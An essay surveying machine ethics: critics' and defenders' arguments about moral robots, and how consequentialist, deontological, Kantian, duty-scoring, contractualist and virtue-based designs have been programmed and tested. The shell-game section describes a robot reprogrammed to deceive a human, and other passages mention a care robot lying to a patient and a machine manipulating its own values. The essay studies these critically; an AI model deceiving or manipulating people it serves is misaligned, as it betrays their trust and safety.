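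The argument from trust is the weakest. The critics find it inconsistent to promise a robot that is both unpredictable and trustworthy. Winfield shares their doubts and notes that nobody had run the field trials that could settle the matter. Even Formosa and Ryan accept that moral reasoning could reduce trust. A bomb that always explodes is easier to predict than a weapon that may hold its fire when it detects a child, and a care robot might deceive a patient with dementia for her own good. Winfield thinks explanations matter more for trust. An elderly person should be able to ask her robot why it did something, or what it would do if she forgot her medicine. A robot with fixed rules can answer those questions at least as easily as one that weighs principles.

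Should a robot refuse immoral orders? Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone can say which orders those are, and they ask whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. The replies differ:

- Formosa and Ryan say that one should usually respect the person's choice, though it depends on how drunk she is.
- Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, ranks wellbeing above pleasure.
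- Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson would have the robot contact the doctor instead of bringing the wine, if the doctor had asked to hear about heavy drinking.
- Neely says it depends on what the robot is for. One that the person has accepted as a guardian of her health should probably refuse, while one that serves as a second pair of hands should bring the wine. In a hospice, the harm to her health would hardly matter.

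The defenders of moral machines disagree about what a robot should do about a glass of wine, which helps the critics' case. But human carers face the same uncertainty and still have to act. A fixed rule can also go wrong, as in the critics' own example of a car that won't start when its driver has been drinking, even if she is fleeing a violent partner.

A few enthusiasts expect robots to become better moral reasoners than people, because robots don't get tired, angry or greedy. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" assumes a known standard of moral truth, and that people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan think one can avoid the first problem. A driver with a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct, whereas a self-driving car could use the time to weigh moral considerations. That is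 an improvement only if the car weighs the right ones, so part of the problem remains. Poulsen compares the worry about losing moral skill to Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories. Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously and advise caution about handing over care work.

Finally, building moral machines might teach people about morality. The Andersons say that their program derived a principle of medical ethics from experts' judgements that nobody had stated before. The critics reply that emotion and circumstance shape how people reason, so a machine built on ethical theory reveals little about human reasoning. Whoever is right, this argument supports laboratory work, not selling the machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium only on commercial robots that claim to reason ethically, so the research could continue. Winfield called the moratorium premature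 in 2019 because commercial development had not started.

### What moral competence takes

In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017) uses a list by the psychologist Bertram Malle of what a robot would need to make good moral judgements: a moral vocabulary, a system of norms, moral thought and feeling, the ability to decide and act on these, and the ability to explain and discuss moral judgements. She found no artificial system that came close to meeting these requirements. The working demonstrations covered single situations, such as keeping another robot out of a hole or deciding whether to remind a patient about medicine. She also doubts that machines will meet the requirements soon, partly because human morality seems to grow out of biology. The philosopher Patricia Churchland traces it to mammals' attachment to their young and to the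 pain of being shunned, and robots have neither.

Sharkey therefore wants to keep robots out of roles that call for moral competence, meaning those in which someone has to interpret a social situation and no single answer is correct. A robot teacher would have to decide when to praise a child and when to restrain him, and even a robot barman might have to decide whom to stop serving. She has no objection to robots elsewhere and thinks they can offer people a great deal.

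Part of her evidence is out of date, because robots run by language models now have a large moral vocabulary and can give reasons for what they do, whether or not they understand what they say. The argument from biology is also weaker than it looks, because it explains how humans became moral but doesn't show that there is no other way. The Andersons argue that a robot needs to recognise people's feelings but is better off without its own, because emotions often lead people to act badly. Still, a robot that talks well about a family quarrel may not be able to interpret one correctly through a camera and microphone, and it seems fair to ask for proof that it can before leaving it in charge of a child.

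She gives too little weight to one drawback of her policy. The Andersons point out that there are too few human carers, so without a robot, some old people who want to stay at home would have no one to care for them.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) make a related complaint about language in *This "Ethical Trap" is for Roboticists, Not Robots*. They examined the publicity about one of Winfield's experiments, in which a robot tried to keep others from falling into a hole, and concluded that it was misleading to suggest that the robot made ethical decisions. They hold that an ethical decision must be part of an agent's growing ethical expertise. As Sharkey explains, this means that a machine must sense the world, rate how acceptable the situation is and reprogram itself to do better next time. Winfield's robot could not reprogram itself. When it failed to save everyone, it needed better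 engineering, and talk of its ethics hides the engineers' role, as Johnson and Miller warned.

Winfield argues that the intention behind an act makes it ethical, and that a robot embodies its designers' good intentions. This nearly grants the point, because the ethics then belong to the designers. But Miller and colleagues set an odd standard for anyone who cares about safety, because a robot that rewrites its own values would be harder to inspect than one that can't, and its makers might not know how the robot they had sold would behave.

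### The shell game

Winfield himself supplied some of the best evidence against ethical robots. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) begins with a story about a woman who plays a shell game against a swindler. Her robot uses X-ray vision to see which cup hides the ball and points it out to her.

To test a version of this, they put two Nao robots, humanoids 60 cm tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with two marked spots that served as buttons. One button was right and the other wrong. A red robot played the human and walked towards one of them without knowing which was which. A blue robot knew the answer. On top of its ordinary controls, the blue robot had an "ethical layer", a program that ran about once a second and went through these steps:

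1. It generated five possible actions: go to the left button, go to the right one, point to the left one, point to the right one, or stay put and do nothing.
2. It predicted where each action would leave both robots. It took the "human" to be heading for whichever button lay closest to her direction of movement, and assumed that she would change course if it pointed to the other. If the two paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both robots would stop there.
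3. It scored each predicted outcome and imposed the action with the best score, as long as the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

The score for each robot depended on its final distance *d* from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

With distances in metres, a robot that ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one half a metre away from it scores about 0.92. The layer then turned the two robots' scores into a single number. In the helpful version, it counted only the human's score. Vanderelst and Winfield made two other versions by changing the one line of code that did this.

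| Version | Score it maximises | Human heads for the right button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The human's | Does not interfere | Waves its arms and points to the right button |
| Competitive | Its own | Blocks her path | Ignores her and goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The aggressive robot gained nothing by its deception and never went for the right button itself. It used the same predictions as the helpful one, including the prediction that the person would follow its advice.

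The experiment was small, and the "human" was a robot that always obeyed the pointing arm. A real player would probably stop listening after losing twice. These limits hardly affect the main result, which is about software. A robot can cheat someone with the same knowledge it needs to help her. How easily a helpful robot can be changed into a cheating one depends more on the design. Here all the values were in one line of code, which Winfield later called a single point of vulnerability. Values spread through a large network would be harder for a vandal to edit by hand, but also harder for an inspector to check.

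So a robot's values are only as reliable as the control over who can change them, whether that is the manufacturer, an owner with the password or a hacker. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it could operate. They thought this would not stop a determined hacker or a designer who wanted an unethical robot, and concluded that the remedy has to come from law. Winfield went further in a blog post on Robohub, *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*. Two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but he now seriously doubted that anyone should put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even under strong governance.

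He did not give up on the research. In *Machine Ethics: the design and governance of ethical AI and autonomous systems*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019) propose that users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society examine a robot's ethical rules before anyone uses it. The robot would log every ethical decision, and reviewers would check all of them during a probationary period. These measures would help more with careless makers than with criminals.

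### Fixed rules and smaller jobs

Designers can take a middle position between giving robots moral judgement and keeping them out of sensitive work. They can fix safe behaviour in advance and narrow the robot's task until few moral choices are left.

Poulsen would let robots make some moral judgements but puts safety first. He gives the example of a powered wheelchair that stops when its sensors detect something close ahead. An impatient patient may take over the steering, which respects her independence, but the chair takes back control if she is about to hit someone. He would give a surgical robot no moral freedom, because changing the plan during an operation could injure the patient. The 102 participants in one of his studies found a care robot that adapted to each user's values acceptable. That is encouraging, but it does not show that such a robot prevents harm.

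The Andersons draw the line by agreement. Where ethicists do not agree on the right behaviour, they would not let a machine act alone.

Robbins has since developed the idea of narrowing the task, in a proposal called "envelopment". Formosa and Ryan illustrate it with a dishwasher, which washes dishes inside a box and so can't hit anyone in the kitchen, as a humanoid robot at the sink might. For an AI system, the box consists of knowing its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. A driverless car would need special zones closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, with signs it can read in any weather. Formosa and Ryan object that people outside these zones would still be exposed to human drivers, who they expect to be more dangerous than driverless cars. A person or an animal could also get into a zone, or a car could break down in front of another.

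They are right about cars, but a car is close to the worst case for this approach. It can't safely freeze in fast traffic, and nobody can consult a human in the half second before a crash. Many other robots can stop and wait for a person with little trouble. Fossa warns that a robot that freezes whenever a moral question arises will lose much of its appeal, but a robot that folds laundry would hardly ever face such a question.

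Even for cars, the contrast between fixed rules and moral judgement is less sharp than it sounds. Formosa and Ryan imagine a simple car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it can't avoid a crash, swerves towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They call this an explicit moral judgement. But a programmer who wrote "swerve into the emptier lane", with no mention of happiness, would produce the same crashes. In machines this simple, who chose the rule matters much more than whether the software contains a moral word.

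### The refused medicine again

One of Formosa and Ryan's main examples is a patient who refuses her medicine. They point out that a robot designed only for safety might try to make sure she takes every dose. They prefer something like the Andersons' reminder robot, which weighs the possible harm against respect for her choice, then decides whether to remind her again and whether to tell an overseer.

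Most of this can be decided in advance, though. When the elderly woman gets her robot, she and her doctor could go through her drugs and agree on what the robot will do if she refuses each one. If she refuses the vitamin, the robot reminds her once and drops the subject. If she refuses the heart drug, it tells her that it will call the nurse after the second missed dose, and then does so. She could also decide in advance what the robot may tell her daughter. The robot then doesn't have to make a judgement when she refuses a drug, and she knows what it will do.

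The plan fails when something unexpected happens. The patient may be confused and think that she has already taken the pill, or she may say that there is no point in taking it any more. A simple rule treats both as ordinary refusals. To respond differently, the robot has to notice that something is wrong, which takes some of the social understanding that Sharkey found missing. But it doesn't need the authority to settle the matter. It could respond to anything unusual in the same way, by telling the patient that it is calling the nurse and then calling.

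Somebody still has to decide how unusual an evening must be before the robot calls. A robot that calls too readily will report her private moods to a stranger every week, but if it calls too rarely, she may come to harm. A maker who is afraid of lawsuits will probably choose too many calls. If no one answers at night, the robot again has to press her or leave her alone. Someone who has never met her will have set the default for that case months earlier, and that is also a moral choice.

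That is a real drawback, but the Andersons' own standard also counts against giving the robot the final decision. Winfield and colleagues report that the Andersons once showed their program's decisions to five ethicists. Agreement ranged from 75 to 100 percent, and the most contested question was whether to accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change her mind.

The shell game gives another reason to prefer fixed rules here. If a robot can predict what will persuade a patient to take a pill, the maker could use it, with a small change to its code, to sell her pills she does not need. A dishonest maker could also tamper with a list of fixed rules, but the patient's doctor would have a copy and could check whether the robot was following it.

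## Which ethical theory should a robot follow?

Whether designers fix a robot's behaviour in advance or let it assess each situation itself, they need some account of what makes an action right. Since the early 2000s, researchers have turned most of the main ethical theories into programs. Writing these programs is a good way to find out what each theory demands of a machine, because the programmer has to define things that a philosopher can leave vague, such as how much worse a fall is than a collision.

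### Consequentialism: the robot and the hole

A consequentialist robot has to list its possible actions, predict what each would lead to, put a value on every outcome and choose the best. The helpful robot in the shell game did this, and so did a simpler predecessor. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a small wheeled robot that they called A, after Asimov. They put it in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with an imaginary hole, 60 cm square, in the floor. A second robot, H, played a human. H could steer around obstacles but could not detect the hole, and it drove straight towards it. A had a goal of its own to reach. Twice a second, it went through these steps:

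1. It took the position and heading of both robots.
2. It simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and predicted where each would leave itself and H.
3. It rated the danger to each robot.
4. If H was equally safe whatever A did, A chose a move that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the move that was least dangerous for H.

Winfield and his colleagues illustrate the last two steps with only four moves and a danger scale on which 0 is safe, 4 is a slow collision and 10 is a fall into the hole.

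| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to H |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Turning right is the only move that keeps H out of the hole, so A chooses it even though it would cause a collision. The real program used a smoother formula with the same effect. In the arena, H's own obstacle avoidance turned H away as A came close.

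With one H, A prevented the fall in every run. The team then added a second stand-in, H2, which started at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved one stand-in 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times. Winfield's own account, *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), explains that A had enough time to save one robot, but the videos showed it starting towards one, detecting the other and changing course until it was too late to save either. The same thing happened when the team repeated the test with humanoid Nao robots. Winfield's *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018) reports that the rescuer switched targets in three of five trials and calls it "pathologically indecisive".

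A hesitated because it chose afresh every half second and had no rule about whom to save first. The team had left that rule out on purpose, partly because they thought ethicists should write it rather than engineers. A's predictions about itself were also wrong, because each simulation assumed that A would complete its move, but A might abandon it half a second later. None of this counts against consequentialism, since a good consequentialist would include the time lost by switching. A rule to finish any rescue already begun would probably prevent most of the hesitation.

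The classic objection to consequentialism is more serious. A consequentialist robot would knock one person into a hole if that stopped two others from falling in. A programmer can add a large penalty for pushing people into holes, but the penalty then functions as a prohibition. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) quotes a modest defence of robot A by the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper. She argues that any plausible theory has to give consequences some weight, so A takes account of one kind of moral consideration, even if it can't choose the right action all things considered. That seems a fair verdict on A, but it is a weak argument for letting a robot consider only consequences.

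Engineers can make a robot consequentialist without meaning to. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that engineers who teach ethics this way, by attaching numbers to outcomes, tend to produce a machine that judges actions purely by their results.

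### Deontology as a list of constraints

A robot that follows prohibitions doesn't have to work out how happy anyone will be. It has to recognise what kind of action it is about to take and check it against a list. The best-known design is the "ethical governor" that the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for armed robots in 2007, in the hope that they would obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. The governor is a program between the robot's ordinary controller and its weapon:

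1. The controller proposes to fire at a target.
2. The governor checks the proposal against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the shot.
3. It checks whether any order or rule positively requires force against this target. If none does, the robot holds its fire, even though nothing forbids the shot.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and protected buildings. It may try another weapon or aiming point, and it blocks the shot if no option keeps the harm in proportion to the military gain.

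In one of Arkin's simulations, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because cemeteries are protected. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, classes the governor as a hybrid in which deontology dominates consequentialism, presumably because the fourth step weighs outcomes.

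That step is also the hardest to carry out. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), another survey, concludes that no known governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportionate, and that constraints separating military from civilian targets are also hard to write. Holding fire whenever the governor is unsure is a good safeguard for a weapon, which can nearly always refrain from shooting, but it doesn't help when the weapon is confident and wrong. The same approach does little for a car on a motorway, where doing nothing may kill someone.

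Arkin later took the idea into health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, so carers may misread the patient's feelings, and both may get angry. Arkin and Jaeeun Shim gave a robot a short list of rules about what patient and carer must and must not do. If one of them shouts or swears, for example, the robot intervenes in a way that medical guidelines and experts support. It puts the patient's safety ahead of its other rules. A governor is better suited to this job than to war, because a microphone can detect shouting fairly well and a mistaken intervention causes only a little embarrassment.

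However, Tolmeijer and colleagues note that a machine follows any rule strictly, so the programmer has to write in every exception, which makes the rule extremely long. Two rules may also conflict, and someone then has to decide which takes priority.

### Proving that an action is allowed

In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, the logician behind the PERI experiment, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed that a robot should act only when it can prove that its action is permissible. They used deontic logic, a branch of logic with symbols for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden". Humans choose an ethical code and write it as formulas. Before each action, the robot adds what it knows about the situation to these formulas and searches for a proof that the code permits the action. If it finds no proof, it does nothing.

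In their example, one hospital robot looks after a patient on life support and another looks after a patient who needs expensive pain relief. A harsh code might require the first robot to switch off the machine and the second to save money on the drug. The team wrote down several codes and used a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks proofs, to establish which codes would lead both robots to do the right thing. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) explains that they had to reformulate an existing logic and implement it in a prover called Athena. That logic defines what an agent ought to do partly by ranking outcomes, so even this approach does not sharply separate deontology from consequentialism.

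In 2012 Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor published a version for divine-command ethics, the view that an action is obligatory because God commands it. The method is much the same, except that the formulas now represent God's commands and the robot must prove that its action is consistent with them. The usual philosophical objection is Plato's question of whether God commands things because they are good or whether they are good because God commands them. There is also a practical problem, because a programmer has to enter the commands. Believers disagree about what God has commanded, and the proof would be equally valid whichever list the programmer used.

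The same limit applies to every code of this kind, because a proof is only as reliable as its premises. Contradictions are also a problem because in classical logic anything follows from them, so a robot with two conflicting rules could prove that any action is permissible. Nallur reports that even simple contradictions among rules and situations made it hard to give guarantees. Other logics limit what follows from a contradiction.

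### Reasons that everyone could act on

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, of Carnegie Mellon University, tried in 2018 to derive a robot's duties from reason, without a list of rules. They started from Kant's idea that one should act only on a principle that everyone could follow. On their account, every action has reasons, so it can be stated as an instruction of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The robot then tests whether it could still act on its reasons if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way.

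Let C(x) mean that the reasons apply to agent x, and A(x) that x performs the action. In simplified form, robot r may act only if it can rationally believe that the following is possible:

(for every x, if C(x) then A(x)) and C(r) and A(r)

One of their examples is someone who plans to steal from a shop because he wants the goods and would get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would tighten its security and he would not get away with it. His reasons would no longer hold, so the plan fails the test.

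Suppose a care robot considers telling an elderly woman that her pill is a sweet, because she would believe the robot and swallow the pill. If every care robot lied for that reason, patients would stop believing care robots and the lie would no longer work, so the robot must not lie.

The oldest objection to Kant's test is that one can rig it by describing the reason for an action very narrowly. For example, a robot's reason for lying could pass if it covered only patients called Agnes on the second Tuesday in March, because hardly anything would change if every robot lied in those cases. Hooker and Kim reply that the test applies to the robot's real reasons, which don't include the date if the robot would have lied on Wednesday too. This reply works better for a simple program than for a person, because an engineer can read which conditions trigger the lie. The real conditions are hard to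 find in a large neural network.

The test still requires a robot to predict human behaviour, such as whether patients would stop trusting robots, and the robot could easily get this wrong. The test also only rules actions out. Calling the nurse and dropping the matter might both pass, so Hooker and Kim add principles about respecting autonomy and increasing welfare. They published a set of formulas, which nobody has yet shown to work in a robot on a ward. Others have programmed versions of Kant's principle, and *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists four such papers.

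### Duties with scores

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson start from the judgements that Hooker and Kim wanted to do without. They follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which applies unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross gave no general ranking of these duties and left the weighing to judgement. The Andersons had a program learn how to weigh the duties from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

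Their program MedEthEx, from 2006, was designed to advise nurses on when to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. It scored each option on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, and looked for a rule that fitted the verdicts in four training cases. The resulting rule was that a nurse should challenge a refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or lose a great deal of good. Nallur gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic that could save his life. The program advises the nurse to try again, but the nurse can ignore the advice. MedEthEx was a proof of concept and never had real users, but the Andersons moved on to a reminder program and then to a robot.

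The case of the refused medicine shows how the method works. Suppose the robot can either drop the matter or call the nurse. Each cell below gives the score for dropping the matter, followed by the score for calling the nurse. The scores and verdicts are invented for illustration.

| Case | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect her choice | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vitamin, she is clear-headed | 0 / 0 | −1 / +1 | +2 / −2 | Drop |
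| 2. Heart drug, clear-headed | −2 / +1 | −1 / +1 | +2 / −2 | Call |
| 3. Cholesterol drug, clear-headed | −1 / 0 | −1 / +1 | +2 / −2 | Drop |
| 4. Cholesterol drug, confused | −1 / 0 | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | Call |
| 5. Vitamin, confused | 0 / 0 | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | Drop |

The program uses the differences between the two actions' scores. In case 2, calling scores 3 points better than dropping on avoiding harm, 2 better on doing good and 4 worse on respecting her choice. In case 4, the differences are +1, +2 and −2, respectively.

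The program starts with the most general rule, "always call", and tightens it only as far as the verdicts require. Case 1 shows that calling must bring some gain in avoiding harm, and case 3 shows that a gain of 1 is not enough. This leaves the rule "call if the gain in avoiding harm is at least 2". That rule misses case 4, so the program adds an alternative and tightens it in the same way until it excludes cases 1, 3 and 5. The finished rule is to call the nurse if

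- calling gains at least 2 points on avoiding harm, or
- it gains at least 1 point on avoiding harm and loses fewer than 4 points on respecting her choice.

Suppose the clear-headed patient refuses an antibiotic. Dropping the matter scores −2 on avoiding harm and calling scores 0, so the robot calls for a gain of 2 points. But the ethicists never considered a gain of 2 for a clear-headed patient. They said "call" at 3 and "drop" at 1, and the program's rule favours calling at 2 only because the program started from "always call". If it had started from "always drop", the same five verdicts would have produced a rule that drops the matter. A reviewer can spot this gap in a two-line rule and ask the ethicists for another verdict.

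Hooker and Kim object mainly that intuitions conflict, so a machine that learns from them learns the conflicts too. The Andersons respond by using only cases on which ethicists agree. They also propose an "ethical Turing test", which, according to *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's. The test can reveal that a program has learned badly, but not that the ethicists share a prejudice.

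The scores matter as much as the rule. Whoever scores a missed cholesterol pill as −1 instead of −2 is also deciding whether a clear-headed patient gets a call from the nurse. Her doctor can at least set that score with some authority, and the patient can dispute it.

### Contractualism: the worst-off first

Contractualists hold that the right rules are those people would agree to under fair conditions. In the best-known version, John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. He thought they would protect the worst-off, in case they turned out to be among them. The philosopher Derek Leben turned this idea into an algorithm for driverless cars in 2017.

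For each possible manoeuvre, the car estimates every affected person's chance of survival. It finds the lowest chance under each manoeuvre and chooses the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. If there is a tie, it compares the second-lowest chances, and so on. Here is a small case with invented numbers:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
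| Brake in lane | 95% | 20% | 90% | 20% | 2.05 |
| Swerve left | 60% | 95% | 40% | 40% | 1.95 |
| Swerve right | 40% | 70% | 75% | 40% | 1.85 |

Leben's car does not brake, because braking would leave the cyclist with only a 20 percent chance of survival. The lowest chance is 40 percent whether the car swerves left or right, so it compares the second-lowest chances. These are 60 percent for swerving left and 70 percent for swerving right, so the car swerves right. A consequentialist car that maximised the expected number of survivors would brake. Swerving right causes an average of 0.2 more deaths than braking, but it leaves nobody with a chance as low as the cyclist's would have been.

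Many people will find that attractive, because it stops a car from sacrificing one person whenever the total comes out slightly better. But it gives very bad results when a tiny gain for one person means a large loss for the others. Suppose one manoeuvre gives one person a 10 percent chance of survival and ten others 99 percent each, while another gives all eleven people 11 percent. The first saves ten people on average and the second about one, but Leben's rule chooses the second. The central difficulty is the rule's excessive concern for the worst-off person. The philosopher Geoff Keeling published an article against the algorithm in 2018.

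The veil of ignorance doesn't justify the rule. Someone who knew only that she was equally likely to be any of the eleven people would have a 91 percent chance of living under the first manoeuvre and an 11 percent chance under the second. The economist John Harsanyi made this argument against Rawls in the 1970s. Rawls answered that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning such probabilities. That may be reasonable when choosing the basic structure of a society, but in a crash the number of people involved is known. Rounding the chances to the nearest ten percent would partly fix the rule. No car could measure a difference of one percentage point anyway, and 10 and 11 percent would then count as a tie, so the other people's chances would decide.

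### Virtue: learning from good people

A virtuous robot needs some way to find out what a good person would do, and the most direct way is to copy good people. In 2019 Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and two colleagues formalised this idea, using the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory that we learn what virtue is from people we admire. Their artificial agent proceeds roughly as follows:

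1. It observes what others do in various situations.
2. It registers "admiration", which the program defines as approval of another agent's action, with no claim that the machine feels anything.
3. If it admires the same agent often enough, it treats that agent as an exemplar.
4. It compares the exemplar's actions, keeps what they have in common and stores the result as a trait, such as telling buyers the truth about what one is selling.
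5. It acts on the trait in new situations.

In a care home, such a robot could learn from a good nurse to ask patients why they are refusing a pill. That is probably the best response to the refused medicine that any of these theories offers. A robot using a table of duty scores could ask only if somebody had listed the question among its options.

Nobody can easily check whether a robot follows virtue ethics. An inspector can learn from a list of prohibitions what the robot will not do, but she learns almost nothing from "act as a kind nurse would." Tolmeijer and colleagues add that one can't establish a virtue by watching a few actions, since the reasons behind them also matter, and that somebody has to choose the exemplar. A nurse chosen as the exemplar may be brusque with patients she dislikes, and a program has no sure way to distinguish her faults from her virtues.

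Supporters of virtue ethics reply that rules and rewards do not account for lasting dispositions. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes virtues as dispositions that persist when incentives, partners or contexts change. A robot that is honest only because it is rewarded for honesty may stop being honest when the rewards stop. Stenseke, in a doctoral thesis that draws on virtue ethics, argues for developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices they will join. Both points are good advice for training a robot, but an inspector would still want to test the trained robot in situations it had never met, because ordinary testing may not show whether its dispositions persist.

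### What researchers have built and how they tested it

Tolmeijer and colleagues classified every implementation they could find. They list 15 systems as deontological, nine as consequentialist, two as particularist (judging case by case without general principles) and 12 as hybrids. Four let the user choose the theory, and eight fitted no category clearly. None relied on virtue ethics alone. Five years later, Zhong and colleagues list seven papers under virtue, so virtue ethics is now less neglected. The most recent survey is Krah and Tröschel's *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (2026).

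The totals should be read with caution, because experts disagree about how to classify some systems. Vanderelst and Winfield built a humanoid robot that predicts outcomes and scores them by Asimov's laws. Tolmeijer and colleagues call it consequentialist, while Zhong and colleagues call it rule-based. Both descriptions are fair, since the robot calculates consequences to check whether it would break a rule. When Tolmeijer's team sent their classifications to the people who built the systems, 12 of the 18 who replied suggested changes or extra references, most of them minor.

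The surveys' findings about testing are more worrying. Over half of the systems in Tolmeijer's survey had only an informal evaluation or none at all. Of the rest, about half had been tested and half had some kind of formal proof. Only about a quarter involved a real or simulated robot. There were no shared benchmarks and no agreement on the correct output. Three of the ten systems in Nallur's comparison had studies with users.

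Many researchers instead run their program on a philosophical dilemma and see whether it gives a sensible answer. Nallur describes four popular ones:

- In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five workers unless someone steers it towards one.
- In the burning room, a robot must decide whether to risk itself to save an object, without knowing how much the object matters to its owner.
- "Cake or death" concerns a machine that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and that may manipulate its own values to avoid the harder choice.
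- In the lying dilemma, a care robot could use a lie and some guilt to get a patient to exercise.

Nallur defends dilemmas as the best test available until someone proposes another. But passing one shows little about how a robot will behave in its everyday work, and a programmer who knows the dilemma in advance can hard-code the answer. It would be better to do as Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest and collect typical cases from one field, such as home care, along with answers that its practitioners agree on.

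### Five tests

The theories can also be compared as engineering proposals, by what information each needs, how much computing it takes, whether anyone can verify what the robot will do, whether the robot can explain its choice, and how badly it fails when its sensors are wrong.

| Theory | Information | Computing | Verification | Explanation | Faulty perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Predictions, and a value for each outcome | Heavy | Possible in simplified worlds | Predicted outcomes | Errors grow as it looks further ahead |
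| Constraints | Correct labels for people, places and actions | Light | Easiest | The constraint that blocked the action | Wrongly blocks or wrongly permits |
| Universal reasons | The real reason, and how others would react | Light for the logic, heavy for the forecast | Only the logic | The reason itself | Tests the wrong reason |
| Prima facie duties | Duty scores and expert verdicts | Light after training | A person can read the rule | The duties and similar cases | A wrong score can reverse the choice |
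| Contractualism | Each person's chances under each option | Light once it has the chances | Only the formula | Who would be worst off | One wrong estimate can decide everything |
| Virtue | Many examples of good conduct | Often heavy in training | Hardest | "The exemplar did this" | Hard to predict |

Consequentialism requires the most information. Winfield's robot A relied on an overhead tracking system to locate everything around it and a laptop to run its simulations, and its programmers had told it about the hole. It would have none of that help on a real pavement. In the burning room, even perfect sensors would not be enough, because the robot would also need information about what its owner cares about.

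The laptop could simulate about 300 seconds of action in each half-second cycle, so A could consider at most 30 moves, looking ten seconds ahead for each. Looking twice as far ahead would have halved the number of moves. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) tests a planner on the case of Hal, a diabetic who can save his life by stealing Carla's insulin. The planner generally ran longer when it had more moral considerations to handle, but an absolute ban on stealing was easy to process, which favours prohibitions when a robot has to act fast.

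The best evidence on verification also comes from the robot and the hole. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the program so that they could apply model checking, in which a computer examines every possible run of a program instead of a sample. They had to shrink the world to a five-by-five grid. They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They also proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to her, it never came to believe that she had fallen in. They could not prove that no human ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between her and the robot.

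Such proofs are valuable, but they concern what the robot believes, so the child will still fall if the robot's camera misses it, even though the theorem holds. They can also be slow. Nallur reports that a later team led by Dennis needed four days to verify four properties of an unmanned aircraft's decisions, so a robot could not repeat the check whenever its surroundings changed.

Explaining a robot's decisions is easier than one might expect, at least for programs of this size. A governor can report which constraint stopped it, and A could print its table of dangers. Most designers haven't made the effort, and only about 35 percent of the systems in Tolmeijer's survey explain their output. A robot that has learned a virtue from examples can explain the least, since its only accurate explanation may be that a nurse once did something similar.

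The theories differ more sharply in how they handle faulty perception. In the crash above, suppose the car has underestimated the cyclist's chance of survival if it brakes, which is really 45 percent, not 20. Braking then gives the highest minimum chance of survival, so Leben's algorithm should have braked, but an error about one person made the car swerve needlessly. The consequentialist car brakes either way because an error about one person has less effect on the total. But a consequentialist robot can also go wrong. If A wrongly detected a hole, it would drive into a pedestrian who was in no danger. If the duty-based robot mistakes tiredness for confusion, it calls the nurse about a cholesterol pill, which is annoying but not dangerous. Arkin's governor fails safely when it detects a cemetery that is not there, but catastrophically when it mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier.

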